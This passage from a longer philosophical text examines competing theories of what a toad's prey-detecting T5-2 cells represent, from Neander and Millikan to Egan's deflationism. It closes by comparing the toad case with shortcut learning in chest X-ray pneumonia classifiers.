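In words, each rival of $m^*$ also keeps together everything that $m^*$ keeps together. He accepts that in some cases there may be no such mechanism, and that the rule would then need refining.

Artiga likes the strategy but has two complaints. First, Democritus's detector also has the function of indicating certain patterns of light, so step 1 collects those as well, and the final cluster may be a mix of peaches and retinal images. Second, not everything an animal can represent is a cluster. Redness, for example, isn't obviously one. Martínez can partly avoid the second complaint, because he claims only that his recipe is sufficient for having a content, not that every content arises in this way, but he would still need another theory to explain how redness is represented.

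### Dragonflies and mosquitoes

Artiga calls his version explanation-based teleosemantics. He starts with the properties that, on Millikan's theory, explain why the consumer of a state has succeeded. These do not include patterns of light. Among them, he picks the property that best explains why the others occur together.

Artiga's main example is a set of neurons that help dragonflies steer towards prey. These "target-selective descending neurons" fire only when a target about one or two degrees across moves in a particular direction through a particular part of the dragonfly's view. When they fire, the dragonfly changes course. In studies Artiga cites, dragonflies catch their prey about 95% of the time.

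Suppose for the moment that dragonflies eat only mosquitoes. Their neurons might then represent the target as a mosquito, as flying, as small or as nutritious. Being a mosquito explains the other three properties, since mosquitoes develop wings, stay small and contain nutrients. Being small doesn't explain why a thing is nutritious or has wings, and being nutritious doesn't explain why it is small. So the neurons represent a mosquito. "Bug" would be too general, because many bugs never grow wings. Artiga compares being a mosquito to having cystic fibrosis, which helps to explain both a patient's inflamed lungs and his infertility, though neither of those explains the other.

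The method also applies to properties outside biology. Honeybees collect water and cool their nests by letting it evaporate. Being H₂O explains why it is liquid and why it evaporates and cools, so the bees represent water. If only one property explains an animal's success, as redness might, the content is that property.

The 95% figure is the share of pursuits that end in a catch, which depends on flying as well as seeing, so we can't infer from it how often the neurons fire at something inedible. Even if they never did, the choice between contents would be no easier, because the dragonfly would be close to the case Fodor imagined, in which the small moving things and the food are always the same objects. The support for "mosquito" comes from the argument about explanation, which would be just as good if dragonflies missed half the time.

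### A toad that eats many species

Real dragonflies also eat aphids, leafhoppers and many other insects. Artiga accepts that no single property then explains all the others, and that the neurons represent something like "a mosquito or an aphid or a leafhopper", and so on. He calls this content slightly disjunctive and thinks "there is a bug" expresses it approximately.

The common toad needs a similar list, which would include earthworms, beetles, woodlice and millipedes. Whether firing at the red earthworm is correct depends on how specific the entries are. If one entry is "earthworm", the firing is correct, even though the worm tastes bad. But being an earthworm does not explain being good for a toad to eat, since some earthworms are not, just as being a bug does not explain having wings. By Artiga's own standard, the entries should therefore be narrower kinds that have actually fed toads.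 The red earthworm is not one of them, so the firing is mistaken. A loose summary such as "there is a small invertebrate" would make the firing correct, so it is not even approximately accurate in this case.

What Martínez should say is less clear. No specialised mechanism produces both earthworms and beetles, since each comes only from its own kind. If some very broad mechanism, such as the animals' shared ancestry, holds the cluster together, it also covers red earthworms, and the firing is correct. If there is no suitable mechanism, the recipe yields no content for the toad.

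A different animal causes more trouble for the list. Suppose someone releases toads on a continent where none have lived, and they feed on a local beetle that is nourishing and worm-like in the relevant sense. No ancestral toad ate this species. If the content is a list of the species that fed ancestral toads, the firing is mistaken every time, even though the toads see the beetle, catch it and thrive. Neander and Millikan, despite their many disagreements, would both call the firing correct. One could widen the list to include any animal that nourishes toads, but then the content would simply be food.

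### Accepting that there is no single answer

In 2021 Bergman argued that indeterminacy is not a defect that a theory must remove. Philosophers agree that a frog's state does not represent distant helicopters, but they disagree about a short range of candidates, from how the prey looks to what makes it worth catching. They also disagree about which of these a good theory should deliver. Taking up a suggestion of Papineau's, Bergman argued that the best explanation for this continuing disagreement is that no candidate is uniquely right.

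This indeterminacy would be a disaster if it meant the state could represent anything. Saul Kripke described that sort of indeterminacy in his book on Wittgenstein, where any record of how a person has used a word fits endlessly many rules for using it in future, so nothing would count as a misuse. Bergman thinks the frog's state is more like the word "bald". No exact number of hairs separates the bald from the rest, but a man with a full head of hair is not bald, and people use the word without trouble. A talking frog could likewise make good use of a sentence that was indeterminate between "there is a fly over there" and "there is a small, dark, moving thing over there".

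A balding man is a borderline case because he is somewhere in the middle of a scale. The red earthworm, though, is clearly worm-like and, on the supposition made here, clearly not food. The uncertainty is about which property counts, being worm-like or being food.

By 2024 Bergman himself had concluded, for a more technical reason, that vagueness "cannot carry this weight". "Tall" has no exact cut-off, and the range of acceptable cut-offs has no exact boundary either. But the candidate contents of the frog's state form an exact set, because each one either meets the theory's condition for being a content or doesn't.

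He still defends indeterminacy, which in both papers he takes to mean that a state has several contents. His view is close to Collier's, except that he doesn't try to limit the number of contents to two. Each content describes one way the present occasion can resemble those on which the animal's ancestors succeeded. A state can therefore be correct in some respects and not others, and more or less correct overall. When a toad's cells fire at a red earthworm, the firing is correct about the shape but mistaken about the food. It is more correct than firing at empty ground and less correct than firing at an edible worm.

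### Whether indeterminacy spreads to human beliefs

Few people would accept that a person's belief that there is a fly in the room is indeterminate between flies and dark specks, and Bergman argues that the way beliefs connect with one another makes it determinate. A person can come to believe that there is a fly by seeing it, hearing it or being told, so there is no single trigger for the belief to represent. The person can then swat the fly, open a window or cover the butter, so there is no single action whose success could fix the content. The common factor in the occasions when the belief is useful is that there is a fly. The frog's state, by contrast, has one main kind of trigger and one use, which leaves room for indeterminacy.

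Learning also affects what the state represents. Bergman imagines a frog that learns to ignore small, dark, moving things when it has just heard the pop of a pellet gun. If its state represented such things, learning would have made the frog miss things it ought to detect, even though it had become a better hunter. It seems more sensible to say the state represented flies or food from the start. If a toad that had tasted a few red earthworms learned to stop responding to them, the same reasoning would suggest that its first response had been a mistake. Toads can learn to treat a feeding hand as prey, so their states may be less indeterminate than those of the simplified frog.

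The argument has two gaps. First, learning might instead change what the state represents, from one set of triggers to another, a point Bergman credits to Schulte. Second, there are beliefs on which nobody could have acted successfully. Bergman discusses Martínez's example, the belief that there was food in the Pinatubo volcano during an eruption. Past successes do not seem to determine how the rule for beliefs about food should extend to such a place. Bergman is optimistic that teleosemantics can deal with this but leaves the defence for another occasion.

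Tolerance about which property of the worm a toad represents leaves a more basic difficulty, the distality problem. The theory Bergman defends in 2024 also counts a pattern on the retina among the contents of the frog's state. He knows that most theorists find this highly implausible, and he leaves open whether to accept it or adopt a stricter theory. If he accepts it, a healthy toad's firing is nearly always correct in at least one respect, whatever is in front of the toad. A stricter theory would need a principle that excludes the retina, which Neander's extra clause and Schulte's appeal to constancy were meant to provide.

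The table gives each answer's verdict on the red earthworm and on the edible beetle that ancestral toads never met. It assumes that the toad gets no meal from the earthworm. If a toad did digest the earthworm, Millikan's and Agar's verdicts on it would change to "correct".

| Answer | What T5-2 firing represents | Red earthworm | Unfamiliar edible beetle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neander | A worm-like moving object | Correct | Correct |
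| Millikan | Food | Mistaken | Correct |
| Agar | Worm-like moving food | Mistaken | Correct |
| Collier | A worm-like object and, separately, prey | Correct about shape, mistaken about prey | Correct about both |
| Martínez | The kind that unites the properties of toad prey | Depends on how broad the kind is | Depends on how broad the kind is |
| Artiga | One of the kinds of animal that fed ancestral toads | Mistaken | Mistaken |
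| Bergman | Several of these at once | Correct about shape, mistaken about food | Correct about shape and food |

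## Whether the science of the toad needs content at all

All seven answers in the table presuppose that T5-2 firing represents something. Egan doubts that the science of the toad needs this assumption. She thinks Neander's work on the toad should end the dispute among teleosemanticists in favour of "worm-like", because "prey" and "food" only loosely describe what makes the cells fire. But she also thinks that neither functions nor contents help explain how a toad recognises its prey.

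The second verdict goes against a general argument that Neander gives in *A Mark of the Mental* before she turns to the toad. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Physiologists explain bodies and brains by dividing them into parts and stating what each part is for, in a sense that allows a part to work abnormally.
2. Some of the brain's functions are cognitive, and cognitive scientists use the same notion of function to explain them.
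3. Cognitive scientists treat cognition as information processing. Information in this sense cannot be false: if smoke carries the information that there is fire, there is fire.
4. Yet they also describe states that are about things and can be mistaken. The information makes the states about something, and the functions make mistakes possible.
5. Therefore, current explanations of cognition support a theory that combines information with functions.

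Egan rejects the claim in step 2 that cognitive scientists use the physiologists' notion of function, and the claim in step 4 that functions are what make mistakes possible. Selected function is one version of the notion of function used here, so if Egan's objection succeeds, it applies to selected functions too.

### Finding the cells first

Egan divides the explanation of prey recognition into two tasks: finding the cells that play the right part in the process, and specifying exactly what makes them fire. Ewert did both by moving strips of cardboard past toads and measuring how the toads and their individual cells responded. He did not need to know what ancestral toads gained from having such cells. A toad with the same wiring but no evolutionary history would have produced the same response curves.

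Scientists have to find out what the cells respond to before they can say what natural selection favoured the cells for responding to. Once they know what the cells respond to, Egan argues, they have essentially finished explaining how the toad recognises prey. She concludes that teleosemanticists "have the order of explanation backwards". Neander had emphasised that evolution, growth and learning tuned the toad's visual pathways to certain stimuli. Egan thinks this is almost certainly true but plays no part in the explanation.

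Ewert's work largely supports her. He did speculate about functions, suggesting for instance that a seasonal change in the toad's preference for contrast helps to stop it hunting before hibernation, but his measurements would be unaffected if he was wrong about that. A defender of Neander could reply that functions came in earlier, when Ewert decided to study *prey-catching*, since this word describes what the behaviour is for. But that was a choice about what to explain, and we can observe that toads eat what they catch without knowing their evolutionary history.

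Egan treats content similarly. In her view, saying that T5-2 firing represents a worm-like object at a certain place is a convenient way of describing what the cells respond to. Ewert's curves show how much the firing rises as a strip gets longer and how much it falls as the strip gets taller. The description in terms of content leaves out these amounts and adds no prediction about which strips will make the cells fire.

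### Content as a gloss

Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, distinguishes the "theory proper", which explains a cognitive capacity, from a gloss, which relates the theory to our ordinary ways of talking. Her standard example is David Marr's theory of how vision finds edges. On this theory, part of the visual system computes a mathematical function called the Laplacian of a Gaussian:

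$$\nabla^2 (G * I).$$

Here $I$ is the brightness at each point of the retinal image, $G *$ blurs the image slightly to remove noise, and $\nabla^2$ measures how quickly the rate of change in brightness is itself changing.

In an invented example that leaves out the blurring, six neighbouring points have brightness 10, 10, 10, 30, 30 and 30. For each of the four inner points, adding the values of its two neighbours and subtracting twice its own value gives 0, 20, −20 and 0. The switch from positive to negative marks where the brightness jumps.

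This calculation can be described without mentioning objects, and it could be carried out even in a world where jumps in brightness indicated nothing. It helps an animal to see because, in our world, jumps that show up at several levels of blurring usually come from a change in depth or in a surface's angle, lighting or reflectance.

Egan's theory proper therefore has three parts: the mathematical function, the processes and structures that compute it, and facts about what the results correlate with in the animal's normal surroundings. She thinks these are enough to explain the system's successes and occasional failures. The claim that the system represents edges is a gloss on the theory. It links the theory to the ability scientists set out to explain, which is seeing, and helps them keep track of what happens at each stage. A gloss can also stand in for a mechanism that nobody has found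 yet, since a vision scientist might say that some structure represents edges before anyone knows what the structure is or how it works.

The right gloss depends on what the scientist wants to explain. Egan's *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, which discusses her 2025 book, pairs each of the three usual readings of the frog's state with a different aim. A scientist might choose "fly" to explain the frog's place in its environment, "food" to explain how the process helps the frog survive, and "small dark moving thing" to explain how the prey-catching mechanism works.

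Egan treats the distality problem in the same way. Scientists usually prefer to mention the object rather than the retinal pattern, because this makes it easier to explain how the animal deals with its surroundings.

She accepts only some glosses. For example, a brain state could represent share prices only if it tracked the market, which would require some causal connection between the two. She also thinks that the cells and their causal roles are real, whatever anyone says about their content.

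### What counts as a mistake in a damaged toad

On Egan's view, a state can still misrepresent, but only relative to a gloss. If the gloss is "fly" and the state occurs when there is no fly, it misrepresents.

Damaged toads make this harder. In her 2015 essay *Why I'm Not a Content Pragmatist*, Neander mentions a stunned cricket that somebody moves sideways past a toad with neurological damage. On her account, if the toad's cells fire, they misrepresent the cricket as worm-like, just as the T5-2 cell in Ewert's lesioned toad misrepresented a strip moving sideways.

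This result is hard to get if "worm-like" only restates what makes the cells fire. After the lesion, sideways strips were among the things that made that cell fire. We can count its response to them as a mistake only if we judge the damaged toad by the standard of a normal one. Neander can say that natural selection sets that standard.

Egan has a different standard, which she explains with an adding machine. Suppose the machine's physical states stand for numbers. If it receives 57 and 43 and goes into the state for 100, it has added correctly. If it goes into the state for 99, it has miscalculated. If it breaks down and goes into a state that doesn't stand for any number, it has malfunctioned without giving an answer. We can draw these distinctions without knowing the machine's history, as long as we know that it adds and which states stand for which numbers.

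Ewert's model of the toad can be treated the same way. In the earlier invented example, a strip moving sideways gave 8 units of excitation minus 12 of inhibition, or −4. A lesion that removes the inhibition changes the result to 8, which is wrong if the circuit is supposed to subtract. But one could also say that the damaged circuit correctly computes the excitation alone. Egan's best reason for saying that the circuit is supposed to subtract is that subtraction explains how toads tell prey from other things.

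This is enough for Ewert's experiments, in which each toad started out intact. The two standards could give different results if an epidemic damaged the thalamic region of nearly every living toad. A biologist describing toads as they now are might find no ability to distinguish prey, and so no reason to say that the circuit should subtract. Neander could still say that the circuit was failing to do what it was selected to do. Selected functions therefore give a more stable standard of damage, but they do not better explain why any particular cell fires.

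### Neander's case against content pragmatism

Neander wrote her 2015 essay after commenting on a conference talk by Egan. The essay criticizes content pragmatism, which she describes as the view that mental content is not real but is still useful to ascribe, and that which content we ascribe depends on our explanatory aims. She argues that this view is hard to keep separate from three others: dualism (content is a basic feature of the world), eliminativism (content doesn't exist and scientists should stop mentioning it), and naturalism (content is real and depends on facts that do not themselves involve content).

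Her first argument is that explanatory aims have content too. If I aim to explain how vision works, my aim is about vision, not economic recessions. A pragmatist who uses such aims to settle what a toad's cells represent leaves the content of the aims unexplained, and treating content as an unexplained starting point looks like dualism.

In the comments below the essay, Egan replied that she was describing how cognitive scientists ascribe content, not what content really is. Neander then wondered how much they disagreed. But Egan goes further in her book, where she extends her account to ordinary beliefs and holds that ascribing content to mental states always has a pragmatic motive. This makes the argument about aims relevant again, because a scientist's aims are ordinary mental states.

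Neander also asks whether the notion of content will still be useful when science is complete. If not, the pragmatist is an eliminativist who keeps using the notion until then. If it will still be useful, it is hard to explain why unless content is real.

Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan’s Deflating Mental Representation*, describes Egan's comparison between attributing content and measuring temperature. We can say that an object has a temperature of 20°C without supposing that it contains a number. The number is useful because the scale's structure matches that of temperature. Similarly, "there is a worm-like object" might help us describe a state of the toad without being part of that state. Orlandi replies that a realist will ask why such descriptions pick out the right causes of behaviour, and will answer that the states really do have contents.

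Neander also argues that the content of the toad's state matters only when we explain a cognitive capacity such as vision. A pragmatist might say that "prey" is the right content for ecology, "food" for explaining why the representation is adaptive, and "worm-like" for explaining vision. Neander replies that an ecologist needs the concept of prey but the toad does not. To explain how toads get fed, a biologist need only say that they recognise a configuration of features that edible animals often have, and that this recognition sets off their hunting.

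She adds that several capacities can give one state a more complicated content without giving it rival contents. T5-2 firing helps the toad recognise prey, locate it and start a turn. Its content could therefore include both the claim that something worm-like is over there and an instruction to turn that way. The claim could be right even if the toad turned badly.

These are good replies to the idea that every branch of biology needs its own content for the toad's state. But Egan can extend the first. If the ecologist can talk about prey without attributing a representation of prey to the toad, a vision scientist can talk about length, height and direction of movement without attributing representations of those. Neander needs a reason to treat vision science differently. One reason she mentions is that we cannot understand a process as recognition unless we interpret it as recognising something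 *as* one thing rather than another. Egan would agree that we need this interpretation, but say that it belongs in the gloss.

Neander doubts that content would be unreal even if two scientific approaches explained the toad equally well but supported different contents. The toad's state might really represent food relative to one approach and something worm-like relative to the other. That would bring her close to Collier's proposal of two contents, although she thinks the information-processing approach is the most illuminating.

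### Whether content can be part of the theory

Another objection to Egan concerns how scientists find the relevant cells. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, argue that neuroscientists look for activity that correlates with something they provisionally take it to represent. They then revise their ideas about the activity, its content and its function together. Since content is so important in this process, Mace and Roskies think placing it outside the theory is artificial.

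Egan's *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies* distinguishes the features that experimenters vary from the content they ascribe. Scientists need to know how neural activity relates to those features, and Egan includes that relation in her theory. But she denies that a guess about content becomes part of the finished theory just because it helped somebody find the cells. This seems right for the toad. Ewert needed to vary the length and height of his strips, but he could have compared the cells' firing with the toads' turning without deciding what the firing represented.

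Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, makes the stronger claim that some finished theories need content. Heemskerk accepts two conditions that Egan sets. Scientists must distinguish neural states partly by their contents, so that a change in content affects what the system does or how it does it. And something other than convenience in communication must determine the content.

The example is a 2017 study of face recognition in macaque monkeys by Le Chang and Doris Tsao. They described each face with 50 numbers, of which 25 were for shape, such as the width of the face, and 25 for appearance, such as the texture of the skin. In their model, a cell multiplies each number by a weight of its own and adds up the results:

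$$r = a_1 f_1 + a_2 f_2 + \dots + a_{50} f_{50},$$

where $f_1$ to $f_{50}$ describe the face, $a_1$ to $a_{50}$ are the cell's weights, and $r$ is its response. Mathematicians call this a dot product.

In an invented version with only two numbers, a face scores 3 for width and 5 for skin texture. A cell that weights width by 2 and texture by 0 gives a response of 6, while a cell that weights width by 0 and texture by 2 gives a response of 10. Both cells compute a dot product, so the name of the function does not distinguish them. Heemskerk argues that the scientists distinguish them by content, since one type of cell represents mainly shape and the other mainly appearance. The weights differ too, but mathematics does not explain why a cell has its particular weights, which reflect the aspects of a face it responds to.

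Egan could reply that her theory proper already includes facts about what neural states correlate with, so she can distinguish the two types of cell without mentioning content. Heemskerk thinks correlation is too loose. Faces correlate with hands, for example, but hands have nothing to do with recognising faces. To narrow the candidates, Heemskerk asks what the system can detect and what information later parts of the brain can recover from the cells' activity.

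Suppose a neuron fires 50 times a second at green and 100 times a second at blue. A scientist can tell from the recording which colour the animal saw. But if the neurons that receive its signals respond the same way to any rate of 50 or more, the animal cannot use the difference. So the scientist should not assume that everything readable in the recording is available to the brain.

Heemskerk offers three principles for finding studies in which content belongs to the theory:

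- The study includes a hypothesis about what the system itself can decode.
- It describes the content in technical terms that experimenters can test.
- It concerns a capacity for dealing with the outside world.

By the second principle, even "face" is only a gloss on the macaque study, because Chang and Tsao give a technical definition of shape but not of a face.

Ewert's work does fairly well on this test. Prey-catching involves the outside world, and he defined "worm" and "antiworm" by a strip's dimensions and direction of travel. He also proposed which combinations of cells trigger each movement, though this is less exact than a hypothesis about what the motor system decodes. As a content, "food" does badly because the cardboard experiments did not test whether the cells respond to nutritional value. Heemskerk makes the similar point that flies may improve a toad's chances of feeding even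 if the toad can decode only "little black dots".

If the principles are sound, limits on detection and decoding determine roughly the content Neander wanted, without her appeal to selected functions. Egan could accept those limits as facts about causes and still decline to call the result content. But the limits weaken her claim that convenience settles which content to assign, because which information the later cells can use doesn't depend on what a scientist wants to explain.

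### Dennett's missing middletoad

Dennett's *Eliminate the Middletoad!* (1987), a commentary on Ewert's 1987 article, had already discussed whether meanings explain anything in the toad. Ewert had assigned English meanings to the firing of several kinds of cell. On his account, one kind of T5-2 firing meant that the toad had recognised a stimulus as prey at a certain angle from the centre of its view, while T4 firing meant that something was moving somewhere in the visual field. Together, these firings produced the command to turn.

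Dennett thinks Ewert chose the word "prey" for pragmatic reasons. The correlation between the firing and the stimulus's shape and movement only limited what Ewert could take the firing to mean. He went beyond that correlation partly because what the toad does next is normally appropriate to prey. This reasoning is closer to Millikan's than to Neander's, although Ewert's use of "prey" could include cardboard.

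Nothing inside the toad has to understand these meanings. Dennett calls the imaginary inner reader the "middletoad" and argues that Ewert's model replaces it with simple wiring, which works like a switch that closes only when two signals arrive together. Evolution fixed which movement follows which signals. So far Dennett and Egan agree, because neither thinks the cells respond to meanings.

But Dennett adds that the meanings still explain something. He says they make the whole toad wiser, though not any part of its brain, and that their presence explains how it gets around its world with some skill. Egan would say that the wiring and the facts about the toad's surroundings already explain this. For a single snap, she seems to be right. Dennett's description is more useful for showing what the toad's turning, fixating and snapping have in common, which is that all of them are appropriate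 when there is prey. Egan can accept this, because she expects a gloss to be useful in this way.

### What happens to the dispute

If Egan is right, "worm-like" and "food" are descriptions for different purposes, and there is no further question about which is the true content. When a red earthworm makes a toad's cells fire, the firing is correct on the first description and mistaken on the second. Collier and Bergman would say something similar, but they think the toad's state really has both contents, whereas Egan thinks it has them only relative to somebody's attempt to explain something.

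This also means that Neander's proposal is better only for explaining visual processing, which is the purpose she chose. Millikan and Papineau want to explain why snapping benefits the toad, and for that purpose Egan allows "food". They would have to give up only their claim that "food" is the true content whatever anyone wants to explain.

However, disagreement over what the toad's cells represent does not by itself prove that content depends on our interests. Orlandi points out that the cells may represent something even if we can't say exactly what. The same kind of barometer can measure altitude or the pressure in a tyre, depending on where it is. Similarly, what a state represents might depend on the system it belongs to and not on who is studying it.

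The philosopher Nicholas Shea replies to Egan along similar lines. On his theory, content depends on the correlations that figure in certain causal explanations. Shea argues that content is therefore no more relative to our interests than the properties in any other science, since all sciences use causal explanations. Egan objects that there are too many objective relations to choose from, and that Shea's way of choosing among them still reflects an interest.

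The toad illustrates her point. Neander and Millikan can agree about what makes the cells fire and what makes the snap worthwhile, and still disagree about the content. To show that their disagreement is about the toad, one of them would have to find something about the animal that one content would explain and the other would not, and that the facts they agree on would not explain just as well.

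## An image classifier that relies on a hospital marker

Engineers can change the images used to train an artificial neural network and train it again, whereas nobody can rerun the toad's evolution to find out why natural selection favoured its T5-2 cells. A network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays can resemble the toad's visual system. Something visible in the image makes part of the network respond, and a separate fact, the patient's pneumonia, makes the response useful.

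Such a network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit computes a number from the numbers it receives. The first layer receives the brightness of the pixels, and the last layer gives the probability that the patient has pneumonia. During training, an algorithm compares this probability with a label that gives the right answer. It then adjusts the network's weights, which are the strengths of the connections between units, to reduce the error. This procedure doesn't require the network to base its output on the lungs. If some other feature of the images correlates with the right answer, the network may rely on that instead. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

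### Pneumonia scores that depended on the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gave an early demonstration of an image classifier that relies on a hospital marker, in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They collected 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital, but in only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from Indiana. They trained a network on the Mount Sinai and NIH images and kept the Indiana images for testing.

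They measured accuracy by the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen image with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH, mixed together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The network did much better on the mixed images than on images from either hospital alone. In the mixed set, it could improve its results just by scoring Mount Sinai images higher than NIH images. A rule that did only this had an AUC of 0.861.

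The team trained a second network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. It used a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. But it did not need the token, since most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

The network's score fell from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana because identifying the hospital doesn't help when every image comes from the same place. The network still did about as well there as it did on Mount Sinai images alone, and better than networks trained at a single hospital did in Indiana (0.725 and 0.756).

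A further experiment gives better evidence that the networks used information about which hospital an image came from. Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients each, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH. Pneumonia was equally common in all five sets, but its distribution between the hospitals varied. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 on mixed images and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on mixed images and fell to 0.641 on the Indiana images. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia. The team also could not tell which features the pneumonia networks had used, since the finding about the token came from the network that identified hospitals.

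More recent networks have similar problems. For *Mask of Truth* (2025), Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues blacked out the lungs in X-rays from a Spanish collection and trained networks on what was left. These networks still detected pneumonia in other images from the collection, with an AUC of at least 0.74. On NIH images, their AUC was between 0.52 and 0.55, hardly better than guessing. A radiology resident who looked at a sample of images with the lungs blacked out found only 2 of 35 cases of disease.

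Moving a classifier to a new hospital sometimes does less damage. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on NIH images and tested them on images from Stanford and Hanoi. The networks ranked patients almost as well on the Stanford images as on the NIH images, and better on the Hanoi images, perhaps because the labels there were more accurate. But the cut-off scores that the team had chosen using NIH images no longer worked. One network's detection rate for enlarged hearts fell from 41% on the NIH images to 14% on the Stanford images.

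### A unit that fires at the marker

These studies concern whole networks, but the dispute about the toad concerns one class of cells, so an invented example with a single unit is a closer comparison. Suppose engineers train a network on 1,000 images, 500 of which show pneumonia. A hospital marker appears on 450 of those 500 and on 50 of the rest. One unit in the network fires exactly when the marker is present. The engineers then try the network at a new hospital, where the marker appears on half the images with pneumonia and half of those without.

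| | Training images | Images at the new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia and marker | 450 | 250 |
| Pneumonia, no marker | 50 | 250 |
| Marker, no pneumonia | 50 | 250 |
| Neither | 450 | 250 |
| Errors if the unit represents the marker | 0 | 0 |
| Errors if the unit represents pneumonia | 100 | 500 |

The last row counts a unit that doesn't fire as representing that there is no pneumonia. If only a firing can be mistaken, as in the discussion of the toad's cells so far, the error counts are 50 and 250.

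The unit detects the marker perfectly at both hospitals. If it represents the marker, it works correctly at the new hospital, and the error is in the later layers, which still treat the marker as a sign of pneumonia. If it represents pneumonia, the unit has gone from being right nine times in ten to half the time. Neander and Millikan disagree in the same way about a toad that snaps at cardboard, and counting errors doesn't settle what the unit or the toad's cells represent.

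### How the diagnosis gets into training

The measure of error that training reduces is the loss. To see how it works, suppose that the network's answer depends on this unit alone. Let $h$ be 1 when the unit fires and 0 when it does not. The probability of pneumonia is then

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(wh + b)}},$$

where $w$ is the weight that later layers give to the unit and $b$ sets the answer when the unit is silent. If $y$ is 1 for an image whose label is "pneumonia" and 0 for any other, the usual loss is $-\log p$ when $y = 1$ and $-\log(1-p)$ when $y = 0$. For each image, training changes $w$ in proportion to

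$$(y - p)\,h.$$

Let $w$ and $b$ both start at 0, so that $p$ is 0.5 for every image. The 450 marked images with pneumonia each push $w$ up by half a unit, and the 50 marked images without it each push $w$ down by the same amount. The weight therefore rises until $p$ is 0.9 for marked images and 0.1 for the rest, and the average loss falls from 0.69 to 0.33. At the new hospital, the same network has an average loss of 1.20, which is higher than the 0.69 it would have if it output 0.5 for every image.

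In this formula, the diagnosis appears only in $y$, which affects how far and in which direction each weight moves. Whether the unit fires depends only on the pixels. This remains true when training updates the unit's own incoming weights, because the updates can change which patterns of pixels make the unit fire but cannot make the label one of its inputs. The diagnosis affects the unit through the loss, much as nutrition affects the evolution of a toad's prey-recognition cells through fitness.

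Neander's causal premise therefore applies to training too, since training, like natural selection, cannot favour a sensitivity that was never there. The unit stops firing if engineers erase the marker from an image of a patient with pneumonia, and it fires if they paste the marker onto an image of a healthy patient. By her reasoning, the unit represents the marker. A follower of Millikan would look at the later layers, which use the firing to raise the probability of pneumonia. Raising that probability lowers the loss only when the label is "pneumonia", so on this view the unit represents pneumonia.

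Fred Dretske's theory does not settle the matter either. On his 1988 version, learning gives a state control over behaviour because the state indicates something, and indicating that thing becomes the state's function. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, argues that this leads to a dilemma, which the invented unit illustrates. When the unit fired in training, the marker was always present, and pneumonia was present 90% of the time. If indication requires a perfect correlation, the unit represents the marker, but then no firing during training could have been a mistake. If 90% is enough, mistakes are possible, but the unit indicates both the marker and pneumonia, so its content is indeterminate again.

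The table does not provide enough evidence even for the label "marker". Suppose the hospital with the marker also has a scanner that leaves a faint grain across its images. The marker and the grain would then occur together, so a unit that responded to the grain would produce the same table. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) report this problem in a real network in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*. Images from one make of scanner also had a letter "R" in the corner, so the team could not tell whether the network was relying on the letter or on the scanner's noise.

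Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that nobody can separate two properties without seeing one change while the other stays the same. The 100 exceptions in the training images separate the marker from pneumonia, but only an edited image or images from another hospital would separate the marker from the grain.

### Where the comparison with the toad fails

Pneumonia affects the classifier's loss only through a label, which can be wrong, whereas a worm feeds a toad however it is labelled. In the study by Zech and colleagues, the Mount Sinai labels came from a program that read radiologists' reports and counted an image as positive if the report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Training rewarded the network for agreeing with that program. The label "pneumonia" is therefore the strict counterpart of the toad's food, and a follower of Millikan needs a further reason to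 say that the unit represents the disease.

The designers' intentions might give the classifier a function. People often derive an artefact's function from what its makers wanted, and engineers built the classifier to diagnose patients, whereas nobody intended toads to catch worms. For example, a kitchen scale that shows the wrong weight has failed at its job, even if it has never worked.

The term "shortcut" already depends on such intentions. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes shortcut learning as the learning of "unintended, nonpathologic predictors", such as text on the image. The metal token was a good clue for the network that Zech's team trained to identify the hospital. A unit that responded to the token could be part of a shortcut in one network and part of the intended solution in the other, even if it did the same thing in both.

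The engineers' intentions explain fairly well why the classifier's final answer is wrong when it gives a healthy patient a high probability of pneumonia. They are less helpful for a unit inside the network, because the engineers did not plan it and may not know it exists. If we say that every unit is there for the sake of the diagnosis, then units that respond to simple edges represent pneumonia too. The same problem arose for food and the cells near the toad's retina. Intentions themselves have content, so Neander's objection to relying on explanatory aims also applies to them.

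The other important difference is between a marker and a symptom. Pneumonia makes parts of the lungs look pale on an X-ray, so a unit that responds to these shadows responds to something the disease has caused. Schulte's imaginary toads similarly respond to potassium by responding to the redness it produces. Neander's causal premise does not exclude pneumonia from the content of such a unit, and her extra clause even selects it, since the network responds to the disease by responding to the shadows. (On Schulte's own theory, the unit would probably represent only the shadows, just as the toads represent only redness.) Pneumonia does not cause the marker, however, which is correlated with the disease only because the hospital that uses it sees more pneumonia.

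A unit can rely on a shortcut even when the disease causes the feature it responds to. Doctors treat pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, by inserting a chest drain, and networks trained to detect pneumothorax often learn to detect the tube.

| What the unit responds to | Its relation to the disease | Shortcut? |
|---|---|---|
| Shadows in the lungs | The disease causes them | No |
| Hospital marker | More common where the disease is more common | Yes |
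| Chest drain | The disease leads doctors to insert it | Yes |

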